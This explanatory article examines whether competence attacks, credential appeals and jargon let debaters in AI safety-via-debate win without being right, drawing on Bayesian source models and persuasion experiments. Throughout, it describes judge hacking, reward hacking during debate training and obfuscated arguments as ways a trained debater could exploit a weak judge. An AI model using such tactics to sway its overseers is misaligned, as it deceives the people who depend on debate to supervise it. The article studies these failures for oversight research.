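# Competence attacks and credential appeals in AI debate: do they win, and can judging rules stop them?

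## How AI debate works, and the two tactics in question

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer is right. The debaters are usually AI models, and the judge can be a person or a weaker model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that the debater arguing for the true answer would tend to win. But a judge who cannot settle the question alone may rely on the wrong cues. A debater could win by making the opponent look incompetent, or by looking like an expert, without having better evidence.

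### The problem debate addresses

Much of AI training depends on people judging a model's output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then pushes the first model toward answers that score well. This works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what they demand of the human. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others are harder, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, where people can't steer the robot through the move but can see whether it landed. In the hardest tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice even with an explanation.

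Samuel Bowman, of New York University and the AI company Anthropic, gave an example of this problem in a 2023 talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Someone asks a model to propose molecules that might treat a new disease. The model may well draw on more knowledge than any one chemist has, but its answer is close to useless if nobody can tell whether it is reliable. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work in such cases.

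The worry is more that training will teach the model to please its supervisor than that the model will refuse to help. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely version of this, in which developers use last year's model to grade the next one. As training goes on, the newer model learns to exploit the grader's systematic errors, and the gap in ability between the two models makes this worse. In a debate, the same failure is called judge hacking, where a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right.

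### The game

In the simplest form of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction that "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning, and the game is zero-sum because one side's gain is the other's loss.

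In the standard example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The debate follows only one line through a huge tree of possible arguments, but if both debaters are strong, the result on that line is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at the board game Go can learn which of two professionals is better by watching them play and counting the score at the end.

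Let H be the judge, treated as an algorithm that answers yes or no in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input). A judge working alone computes H(q) for a question q. If one debater offers an argument x, the system can answer questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "is there an argument that makes the judge say yes?" If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and the first debater wins only with an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". With polynomially many rounds and optimal play, debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists think this class is far larger than what the judge could handle alone.

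However, the theorem lets us choose a judge H for each such problem so that optimal play gives the right answer. We don't get to choose how human judges decide, and the theorem doesn't rule out a human H that outputs yes whenever x sounds as if a professor wrote it.

### What the debaters gain by winning

The exact rewards differ between experiments. Kenton and colleagues ask an AI judge for eight independent votes; if six go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates between people and scored each debater by log₂ p, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to that debater's answer. If the judge starts at 50%, both debaters score −1. If the judge then moves to 75% for one debater, that debater's score rises to about −0.42 and the other's falls to −2.

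A quotation that settles the matter and an insult to the opponent's intelligence earn the same score if they shift p by the same amount. As Irving and Askell (2019) say in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, debaters are trained only to win, and truth affects their score only through what the judge believes. Whether the method works therefore depends on the judge's habits and on the assumption that Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

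The case for debate is easiest to see in a game that people can play. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat or a dog. The judge can't see it, except for a single pixel that each debater may reveal. The honest player marks a small rectangle and says it contains the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass with a dog playing behind it. The honest player points out that grass would extend past the top or bottom of the rectangle, so the liar needs another explanation. Each lie has to fit both the surrounding facts and the earlier lies. Eventually the two disagree about one pixel, and the honest player reveals it.

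Debate only works if the judge can check something. If two debaters have seen a coin land and the judge never will, debate can't establish whether it was heads. The judge can only go by which debater seems more believable, so attacks on competence and displays of expertise would presumably work best in such cases.

Irving and colleagues treat the central claim as an empirical question and list reasons to doubt it, including people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They hope that debaters will come to convince judges through subtle counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship". Irving and Askell suggest that debate may act as an amplifier. Good judges would get better answers than they could have reached alone, but if a judge's ability fell below some threshold, the debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases. *(When) Is Truth-telling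 Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) adds that on vague questions, such as which restaurant to visit, a compelling lie may beat the correct answer.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a more technical difficulty. A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that the opponent can't locate any better than by guessing. An honest opponent may be sure the argument is wrong but have no particular claim to object to. That debater might then make a competence attack in good faith, saying "don't trust this one".

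In the original proposal, nobody has to defend a falsehood, and both debaters may give the same answer. Most experiments instead assign one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Researchers usually call the debater defending the correct answer "honest", whatever it believes. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) objects that lying requires believing the statement false. A model that sincerely holds the wrong view might defend it just as well as its opponent defends the truth, and it wouldn't have to keep a deliberate falsehood consistent.

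### Consultancy, the comparison

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, a version of debate without an opponent, to test whether the opponent adds anything. A single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge and has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. The judge sees both possible answers and can question the consultant for as long as seems worthwhile before deciding. In their version, the consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge reads the same amount of argument per round in both formats.

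They meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which one person likewise faces one expert of unknown reliability. It also resembles ordinary chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect judging a consultancy. But a consultant who must argue falsely half the time is probably a worse adviser than a real model would be, so comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look better than it is. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) therefore drops the forced advocacy, takes the stronger model's own answer, and tests what a critic adds to it.

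In consultancy, the AI has no opponent, so it can claim expertise without being contradicted but has nobody to belittle. Debate adds an opponent who can expose an unfounded claim of expertise but can also be attacked as incompetent. A difference in accuracy between the two formats therefore can't by itself be used to determine the effect of either tactic.

### Competence attacks and credential appeals

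A competence attack is a move that lowers the judge's opinion of the opponent's ability or care instead of refuting a claim. It belongs to a family that logic textbooks call *ad hominem*, "against the person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates the abusive kind with someone who rejects Thompson's plan for the wetlands because Thompson was once arrested for hunting without a license. The family also includes charges of self-interest or hypocrisy, which are not competence attacks.

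A credential appeal asks the judge to believe something because of claimed expertise, authority or professional-sounding language. It is related to the fallacy *ad verecundiam*, which is taking someone's word as evidence when that person is not an authority, or not an authority on the subject. Professional-sounding language alone may be enough to persuade a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) use the term pro-jargon bias for the tendency to treat technical or legalistic wording as a sign of rigor even when it adds no information.

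Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* discusses a 1970 exchange in the Canadian House of Commons that included both tactics. Prime Minister Trudeau had said that a certain government plane would have to refuel in the middle of the Atlantic. A member named Hees appealed partly to his own standing, answering that he had bought the plane for the government and knew it could make the trip with proper stops. Trudeau replied that it might not need to stop at all if Hees came along and breathed into the tank, hinting that Hees was a drunk. Hitchcock considers the joke a diversion with no force as evidence, and therefore not a mistake in reasoning. A debate judge has less reason to care about that distinction, because a diversion can also win a debate.

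A competence attack is a fair reply when a debater supports a claim only with their credentials. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* cites appeals to expert opinion as a standard case in which questioning the person is legitimate.

The boundaries are easier to see with an example. Suppose two debaters are arguing over whether Venus takes longer to turn once on its axis than to go once around the Sun. The correct answer is yes, since one turn takes about 243 Earth days and one orbit takes about 225. Both debaters have a data sheet on the planets, and the judge sees only the lines they quote from it. The sheet also gives the time from one noon to the next on Venus, about 117 Earth days. The dishonest debater, arguing for "no", has quoted the 117 as the time for one turn. Here are five things the honest debater might say.

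| Move | Invented line | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| Objection to a claim | "One turn does not take 117 days. The sheet gives 243 days for the rotation period." | The figure for the rotation period |
| Accusation of a specific misreading | "My opponent took 117 from the row for noon to noon and presented it as the rotation period." | The label on the row that holds 117 |
| General charge of incompetence | "My opponent clearly doesn't understand astronomy, so I would disregard all of this." | Nothing on the sheet |
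| Claim of expertise | "I have specialist knowledge of planetary science, and I can assure you the answer is yes." | Nothing on the sheet |
| Jargon that adds no content | "A rigorous treatment of the governing rotational and orbital parameters supports the affirmative." | Nothing, since it gives no figure |

One way to tell these apart is to check whether the other side could use them too. The dishonest debater could use the general charge word for word, and the expertise line and the jargon after changing "yes" to "no" and "affirmative" to "negative", since none of them depends on facts about Venus. The objection wouldn't work for the dishonest debater, because the sheet does give 243.

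The accusation of misreading is harder to classify. A rule against all personal remarks would forbid it because it makes the opponent look careless, but it also shows the judge where to look. If the debate system lets debaters attach verified quotes, which are passages the system has confirmed to be verbatim, the honest debater can show the row with its label, and the judge can see the error without assessing anyone's ability. The accusation is then legitimate, and probably more useful than the bare objection, because it explains where the wrong number came from. Without the quote, the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. The accusation may still be true, but it then affects the judge in much the same way as the general charge.

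Proving that a debater misread something doesn't prove the answer. Refuting the 117 leaves the question open until somebody quotes the 243. Honest debaters also misread things. Michael and colleagues report a debate about a science fiction story in which the honest debater got part of the story wrong and the judge chose the wrong answer. Partly for this reason, they did not tell their judges to penalise every exposed falsehood as heavily as possible. The original proposal is stricter, because a debater can win by showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments. This keeps debates short but also gives each side a motive to look for small mistakes.

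### Four questions for the evidence

Asking whether these tactics work raises several separate questions, and an experiment may answer only one of them. No experiment appears to have isolated competence attacks in debates with human judges, so much of the evidence on that tactic is indirect.

1. Do the tactics move judges? To find out, one compares debates that differ only in the tactic and looks for a shift in verdicts or confidence. A shift alone isn't proof of harm, since it may be toward the truth.

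2. Do they beat evidence? A judge with nothing else to go on might lean toward the self-described specialist and then drop the specialist the moment the other side quotes the rotation period. Only a test that sets the tactic against a rebuttal the judge can check will show which wins.

3. Do they help the wrong answer more than the right one? Slate Star Codex's *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay, calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because under good conditions it is stronger in the hands of whoever is right. Rhetoric has no such preference. Liu and colleagues built their experiment around this difference, planting the same kinds of rhetoric sometimes on the correct side and sometimes on the incorrect one. A tactic that works equally well for both sides can still do damage, though: the debater who has the data sheet on their side can quote it, and the other has more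 reason to reach for something else.

4. Do debaters adopt them when rewarded for winning? Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetoric to use, and say they did not study whether training would produce it. A judge's weakness matters most if training finds it. Kenton and colleagues think that it usually will, and that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless designers restrict the players; the weakness their own debaters found was a taste for long answers. Whether training would also turn up insults and credentials depends on how well those pay with the particular judge, and on whether the debaters ever try them.

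## When a debater's competence is evidence about the answer

How well an insult works depends on what the judge takes it to show. Suppose Alice defends answer A, Bob defends answer B, and one of the two is correct. Alice tells the judge that Bob is incompetent. Whether this should change the judge's mind depends on how often debaters say such things when they are right compared with when they are wrong.

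### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' theorem turns that comparison into a rule:

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × P(move | A correct) / P(move | B correct)

The odds of A are the probability of A divided by the probability of B. "Prior" means before the judge sees the move and "posterior" means after. P(move | A correct) is the probability that Alice makes the move if A is the right answer. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

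Suppose a judge gives a debater a 50% chance of being right, so the prior odds are 1, and the debater then calls the opponent incompetent. If debaters do this in 80% of debates whether they are right or wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.8 = 1 and the judge should stay at 50%. A judge who wrongly assumes that debaters do it in 80% of debates when they are right but only 40% when they are wrong gets a ratio of 2 and moves to 67%. Rereading the transcript won't expose this mistake, because it is about how debaters behave in general.

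By contrast, the judge can check Alice's claim that two of Bob's statements contradict each other. If debaters show such a contradiction in 30% of debates against an opponent who is wrong and 5% against an opponent who is right, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a judge who started at 50% should now be 86% confident that Bob is wrong. The judge shouldn't move to 100%, because honest debaters sometimes contradict themselves too.

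To be consistent, a judge who accepts the 80% and 40% figures should also treat politeness as evidence that a debater is wrong. On those figures, a debater who is right stays polite in 20% of debates and one who is wrong does so in 60%, so the likelihood ratio for politeness is 1/3. If Alice argues only about the question, this judge's probability that she is right drops to 25%.

Repeated insults make the problem worse if the judge counts each one as new evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice choosing between two experts who disagree should count how many others side with each. He shows that a second person's agreement adds nothing if that person, a "non-discriminating reflector", would have followed the first just as readily had the claim been false. The same algebra applies to a debater who, having insulted the opponent once, is equally likely to do it again whether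 right or wrong. Each later insult has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the judge's odds. A judge who instead doubles the odds each time goes from 50% to 89% after three insults, which is more confidence than the checkable contradiction would justify.

### Assigned sides and identical debaters

Now suppose the charge is true and Bob is the weaker debater. In their experiments, Michael and colleagues randomly assigned which answer each debater defended. Bob is then just as likely to be weak when B is correct as when it isn't, so even solid proof of his general incompetence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

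Bob's ability does affect how the judge should read his arguments, though, and attacking it can work against Alice. Suppose Bob has argued badly, and that strong debaters argue badly in 10% of debates when they are right and 60% when they are wrong, while weak debaters do so in 70% and 80%. Starting from even odds, a judge who thinks Bob is strong gets a likelihood ratio of 6 in Alice's favor and gives her an 86% chance of being right. If Alice then persuades the judge that Bob is weak, the ratio falls to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and her chance falls to 53%. She has given the judge an innocent explanation for Bob's bad arguments, so a judge who treats the insult as further evidence against Bob's answer moves in the wrong direction.

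Michael and colleagues suggest having an identical model argue both sides, which would remove differences in skill. Anything Alice says about Bob's general ability would then apply equally to her. Goldman lists the evidence novices can use to choose between experts as the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. Two copies of one model have the same credentials, track record and interest in winning, so unless the protocol brings in outsiders, the judge can compare only their arguments.

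A judge can still learn something from how the debate goes. Goldman describes a debate in which one expert has an apparent rebuttal to every point and the other never answers any. The novice can't tell whether the rebuttals are sound, but may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more and is probably right. Random assignment undermines the step from knowing more to being right, since knowledge didn't lead either debater to their answer. But if the debaters are equally skilled, the most likely explanation for a lopsided debate may be that one of them had the harder side to defend. Making the debaters identical therefore makes their performance in the debate more informative, even though it makes claims about general competence useless as evidence.

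Some evidence suggests that judges can use performance this way. When Michael and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a lone consultant in 2023, judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. They suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie was a strong signal, whereas an honest consultant could never fully remove judges' doubt. But dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, so the signal probably weakens as debaters get better at lying. Dishonest debaters also often took longer to write, so in rounds where debaters replied in turn, the researchers removed that cue by withholding both speeches from the judge until both were in.

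Style is a much worse guide than substance. Goldman accepts that quick, smooth answers may be a sign that an expert has met the objections before, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. He cites Scott Brewer's point that demeanor is least trustworthy where people can make good money from it. Training a model to win debates creates a roughly similar incentive to appear credible.

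### Debaters who differ or choose their sides

In the original proposal, each debater picks an answer, so general competence can matter a lot. Suppose Alice is right on 90% of questions of this type and Bob on 60%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. The chance that Alice is right and Bob wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. When they disagree, Alice is therefore six times as likely to be right as Bob, which makes Bob's poor record as strong evidence as the checkable contradiction.

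The judge needs to see the track record itself for this, rather than take Alice's word for it. Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. For example, only an expert can predict a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the prediction was right. A debate system could keep similar records on questions whose answers become known later.

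A debater's interests can matter too, if the other debater doesn't share them. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A judge might reasonably want to know that one debater's developer sells the product under discussion. Pointing out that the opponent wants to win doesn't help the judge, because both debaters do.

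The calculation with Alice and Bob also assumes that debaters pick the answer they believe. A debater trained to win has a reason to pick whichever answer the judge is likely to accept. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models given a choice tended to take the side that suited the judge's persona rather than the one that matched their own prior beliefs. When debaters choose this way, their choice of side isn't much better evidence about the answer than an assigned side would be.

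### What the attack earns

Under the log₂ p reward that Michael and colleagues used, an attack that moves the judge from 50% to 67% gains Alice log₂(0.67/0.5), or about 0.42 bits, whether A is right or wrong. Bob loses about 0.58 bits. He can recover this loss by insulting Alice, because the same judge then halves the odds on A and returns to 50%. With this judge, each debater does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

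This incentive would also make a reliable signal unreliable. Suppose that early in training, debaters attacked in 80% of debates when right and 40% when wrong, and the judge learned this correctly. Dishonest debaters could then gain 0.42 bits by attacking more often, and nothing stops them. Once they also reach 80%, the ratio is 1, so an attack no longer indicates who is right, but the judge still counts it as evidence.

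Pointing out a checkable contradiction gains a debater more, about 0.78 bits, but only when the opponent has actually contradicted themselves. At the rates given above, the tactic gains an honest debater an average of 0.23 bits per debate and a dishonest one 0.04. That gap depends on the judge checking, because if an allegation is enough, dishonest debaters can make one as often as they like.

A judge gains less from ignoring an empty insult than a debater gains from a successful one. Michael and colleagues score judges by log₂ of the probability they give the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they request. A judge who moves from 50% to 67% because of an empty insult moves toward the correct answer half the time, so they score about −1.085 on average, compared with −1 for staying at 50%. The loss of 0.085 bits is smaller than the penalty for two extra rounds and about a fifth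 of what the attacker gains. Even judges who get feedback after every debate might therefore be slow to stop reacting to insults.

### The case for character attacks

Many philosophers of argument no longer treat every attack on a person as a fallacy. Bondy (2015) argues in *Virtues, Evidence, and Ad Hominem Arguments* that such attacks are often legitimate simply because they bear on the evidence. Woods argues in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem* that the attack raises a doubt about whether the other side is arguing competently and in good faith, and that drawing that conclusion is not a logical mistake if it stays provisional.

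Douglas Walton worked out the most detailed version of this view. He describes everyday reasoning in terms of argument schemes, patterns of inference that hold by default until someone raises a good enough doubt. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing it. The basic *ad hominem* scheme goes from "X is a bad person" to "X's argument should not be accepted". Its critical questions are whether the premise is true and whether the flaw is relevant to the claim at issue. In the debate about Venus, a known habit of misreading tables would be relevant to Bob's unsupported report of what the data sheet contains, but not to a line he quotes verbatim. A debate judge should probably also ask whether Alice would make the same charge if she were wrong.

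Walton also proposed a credibility function, under which a speaker's standing affects how plausible their arguments are. He warned against worrying too much about exact numbers, since the function is only meant to indicate roughly whether a speaker's standing is high enough. Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026), in *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, turn the function into a switch, in order to study how politicians and language models answer character attacks:

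Accept(A) = LogicalStatus(A) × Ethos(X)

Here A is an argument and X is the person making it. LogicalStatus(A) depends on whether A has survived the objections to its content. Ethos(X) is 1 by default and drops to 0 if an attack on X's character succeeds, and then the audience rejects A however good it is. One example is the 2016 US presidential debate in which Donald Trump said Hillary Clinton lacked the stamina for the job. She could rebut the charge with her record of official travel, or she could call him a corrupt liar. If the attack on his character succeeds, his Ethos drops to 0 and his remark no longer counts, even though her reply did not address her stamina.

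The formula fairly describes how an attack can work on an audience, but it would be a bad rule for a debate judge. Multiplying by zero throws out everything Bob has presented, including verified quotes, whose accuracy doesn't depend on him. If both debaters' attacks succeed, the judge has no arguments or evidence left to use. Rejecting Bob's arguments is also different from accepting Alice's answer, though a judge choosing between two options may easily confuse them.

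### Bayesian accounts of sources

Oaksford and Hahn (2013), in *Why Are We Convinced by the Ad Hominem Argument?*, replace the switch with a probability. In their model an argument is a report from a source who may be reliable or not. An unreliable source is as likely to assert something as to deny it, whatever the facts. If C is the conclusion, a the argument for it and R the statement that the source is reliable, then

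P(a | C) = P(a | C, R) × P(R) + 0.5 × P(not R)

and P(a | not C) has the same form. Suppose someone at 50% hears a tip to invest in a company, from a source who seems almost certainly reliable and who, if reliable, is always right. Belief rises to 99.5%. Then it turns out that the source is a sociopath, and the listener cuts the chance of reliability to 50%. The likelihoods become 0.75 and 0.25, and belief falls to 75%. Now take a smoker who is already 80% sure that quitting is a good idea and hears the same from a doctor. Belief goes up to 99.9%. On learning that the doctor smokes too, the patient makes the same cut in reliability, but belief only falls to 92%. The attack matters less to people who already know something about the subject.

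In this model, discrediting a source removes the support it had given. Even if the listener decides the source is completely unreliable, belief falls back to where it started and no lower, so an attack on Bob can't be a positive reason to believe A.

Oaksford and Hahn tested the model on 32 psychology students, who read short dialogues and rated how convinced one of the speakers should be. In one dialogue, a speaker has heard someone argue that Ford cars drive better, and the other speaker dismisses the source as not knowing "the first thing about cars". Averaged over the different kinds of attack and a control reply, ratings fell from 0.71 to 0.52 when the speaker began with a strong belief in the claim, and from 0.53 to 0.37 when the speaker had only thought it possible. The model's fit to the second drop depends on an inference that this speaker was doubtful before hearing any argument,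 but the experiment never measured that starting belief directly. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, 91% of judges' opening probabilities lay between 45% and 55%. If an attack on Bob's general ability took such a judge to 37% for B, the judge would be less confident in B than before Bob spoke.

The students found the attacks about as convincing as the control reply, which broke no rule of discussion. This result challenges pragma-dialectics, a rival theory that evaluates arguments by rules for orderly discussion. Earlier experiments in that tradition had found that people rate rule-breaking personal attacks as unreasonable. Judges may therefore be persuaded by an attack even when they disapprove of it.

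The model carries over badly to the debaters' overall conclusions. The investment tip was evidence because the source could have kept quiet or advised against the company. A debater assigned to B will argue for B whatever the truth is, so Bob's bare assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence for Alice's attack to cancel. The model works better for particular statements that the judge can't verify. Bob chooses which facts to assert, and if he has already misquoted the data sheet, the judge has good reason to doubt the next figure he gives without a quotation. This is partly why some rules make a debater lose if caught lying. Judges have less need to assess a debater's character when they can check the claims themselves. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for instance, the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer, so its task is to check that answer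 rather than reconstruct a hidden source from the debaters' reports.

Credential appeals have a similar problem. *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) models expert testimony with separate variables for expertise and trustworthiness, and people's ratings in two experiments broadly fitted the model. A debater with an assigned side may have plenty of expertise but no trustworthiness on the final answer. A real planetary scientist assigned to argue "no" about Venus will do so whatever the right answer is, probably more skilfully than an amateur would, so even a genuine credential may give the judge no evidence about which answer is right.

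To keep this in mind, a judge would have to resist the habit of using evidence about a source, which works well elsewhere. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, found that people are extremely sensitive to whether such evidence is relevant in everyday arguments. They think jurors are very unlikely to be able to suppress this sensitivity when a court tells them to ignore a witness's bad character.

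## What persuasion research finds about claimed expertise

If jurors can't disregard a witness's bad character, they probably also have trouble disregarding a good reputation. Psychologists have measured the effect of reputation since about 1950, mostly by giving people the same message attributed to different sources. None of these experiments used an AI debate protocol, so they are only indirect evidence about debate judges.

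### The same article under two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history class a booklet of four articles on current controversies, with a source named at the end of each. They varied the source but not the text. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer (rated trustworthy by 94% of the class) or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda (1%).

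The students gave their opinions five days before reading, right after, and four weeks later. The main analysis covers the 61 who attended all three sessions. Persuasion was measured as the percentage of cases in which a student moved toward the article's position minus the percentage in which a student moved away. Right after reading, this was 23.0% for the credible sources and 6.6% for the others. Students scored about the same on a quiz about the articles (84% and 82%), so the source's name affected whether they accepted an article's position but not how much they learned from it.

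The results varied a lot around the averages. Oppenheimer scored 36% and Pravda zero, but on the future of movie theaters a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune*. The experiment also had no neutral source for comparison, but Hovland and Weiss thought the difference came mainly from students rejecting the untrustworthy sources. If so, the experiment may be better evidence about the effect of discrediting a speaker than about the value of good credentials.

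After four weeks the gap between the credible sources and the others had gone. The net change from students' opinions before reading was now about 12% for the credible sources and 14% for the others. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source. This fading is little help in a debate, since the judge normally decides straight after reading, when the source's name matters most.

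*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of later experiments and found that credible sources usually persuade better, but that high credibility can make a source less persuasive under some conditions.

### Two routes to persuasion

The standard explanation for such variation is that persuasion has two routes. People can think through the arguments (the central route) or rely on an easy cue, such as the speaker's expertise (the peripheral route). Chaiken (1980) drew a similar distinction between systematic and heuristic processing. The central route dominates when people have both the motivation and the ability to think about the message. Otherwise, cues matter more.

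*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) tested the role of motivation. 145 University of Missouri undergraduates listened to a recording in favor of requiring seniors to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students heard that the requirement might start the next year, when it could affect them, and the other half heard that it might start in ten years. The recording was supposedly based on a report by either the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, or a high school class.

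The researchers also varied the arguments. The strong version used statistics and other data, such as evidence that such exams had reversed falling test scores elsewhere. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were equally long.

The table gives the students' average attitudes toward the exam in standard scores, where a difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation. Students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

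| When the exam might start | Carnegie, strong arguments | Carnegie, weak arguments | School class, strong arguments | School class, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | 0.64 | −0.38 | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.12 | −0.64 |

Averaged across the cells, strong arguments scored 1.1 higher than weak ones among students who might have to take the exam, while the Carnegie name added only 0.1. Among the other students, the name added 0.7 and strong arguments 0.3. This is encouraging for debate, since a judge who cares about the answer should behave more like the first group. However, the dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* calls the results of research on personal stakes somewhat unstable. It argues that stakes should make people read without bias only when they have few existing ideas about the topic,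 which is probably true of most debate judges.

Petty and colleagues also asked participants to rate how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Carnegie label raised the average rating from 5.7 to 6.8, but strong arguments raised it more than twice as much, from 4.9 to 7.6. *On the Interplay between Heuristic and Systematic Processes in Persuasion* argues that people may first infer expertise from the quality of the arguments and then rely on that expertise to form their opinion. If so, a judge who explains a verdict by saying that one debater "seemed to know more" may have been responding to the quality of that debater's arguments.

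### Careful readers who can't judge the content

A debate judge is usually motivated to think but may lack the relevant knowledge. *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (Chaiken and Maheswaran, 1994) examined how people respond when they try hard but the message is ambiguous. Participants read a strong, weak or ambiguous message from a source with high or low credibility, and the experiment varied how important the task seemed. When the task seemed unimportant, only the source's credibility affected attitudes, even if the arguments were plainly strong or weak. When the task seemed important and the message was clear, only the arguments affected attitudes.

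When the task seemed important and the message was ambiguous, both the source's credibility and the arguments mattered. Credibility worked partly by making Chaiken and Maheswaran's readers think more or less favorably about the arguments. A judge could therefore read every line, give reasons based on the arguments, and still be influenced by a credential. Suppose that in the debate about Venus, the data sheet had listed the 117 days only as "length of day", which could mean one turn on the axis or the time from noon to noon. A judge might well find the self-described planetary scientist's reading more natural without noticing that the credential had made it seem so.

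Technical language can have a similar effect even when the message is unambiguous to experts. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors an hour-long video of a fictional trial in which the plaintiff alleged that exposure to PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. Each side called one scientist, and only the plaintiff's scientist differed between versions. He had either degrees from prestigious universities and 45 articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure institutions and far fewer publications. He gave the same evidence either in fairly plain language ("cancer of the liver") or in terms such as "hepatomegalocytosis".

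The jurors then estimated the probability that PCBs had caused the illness. When the testimony was technical, their estimates averaged 96% for the scientist with strong credentials and 49% for the one with weaker credentials. When it was plain, the averages were 53% and 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Credentials therefore seem to have helped a lot when jurors couldn't follow the evidence, but not when they could.

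The verdicts are weaker evidence. When the testimony was technical, 91% of jurors found for the plaintiff if his expert had strong credentials, compared with 64% if the expert had weaker ones. Cooper and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this gap, meaning that if credentials made no difference, a gap this large would arise only one time in a thousand. But the two groups had only 12 and 16 people, and with groups that small, the test they name gives a p-value of nearly 0.2.

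The expert with strong credentials was also much more convincing when he was harder to understand. Cooper and colleagues had not predicted this. They speculated that jurors stopped following the content once they heard the credentials, then took the technical language as a further sign of expertise. If the finding holds up, a debater who has established some authority would have a reason to write less clearly.

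This trial resembles a debate more than the other experiments do, because two experts argued for opposite conclusions. But neither side cross-examined the other's expert, so nobody made the plaintiff's scientist explain his terms. Having an opponent may not be enough anyway, since cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see the flaws in scientific evidence, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

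The most relevant meta-analysis, *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010), combined 54 data sets from experiments that measured attitudes at least twice after a message. When people were less able or motivated to think about the message, credibility influenced them more, but only if they had no existing attitude and couldn't form one from the message. Nearly all the judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues started close to 50%, so they had no strong existing view. How much a credential could sway them would then depend on whether the debate gave them enough to form one.

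### Jargon

Specialist vocabulary can impress readers even when the writer claims no credentials. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (Cruz and Lombrozo, 2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Jargon could make explanations more satisfying even though it made them harder to understand. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in otherwise incomplete explanations.

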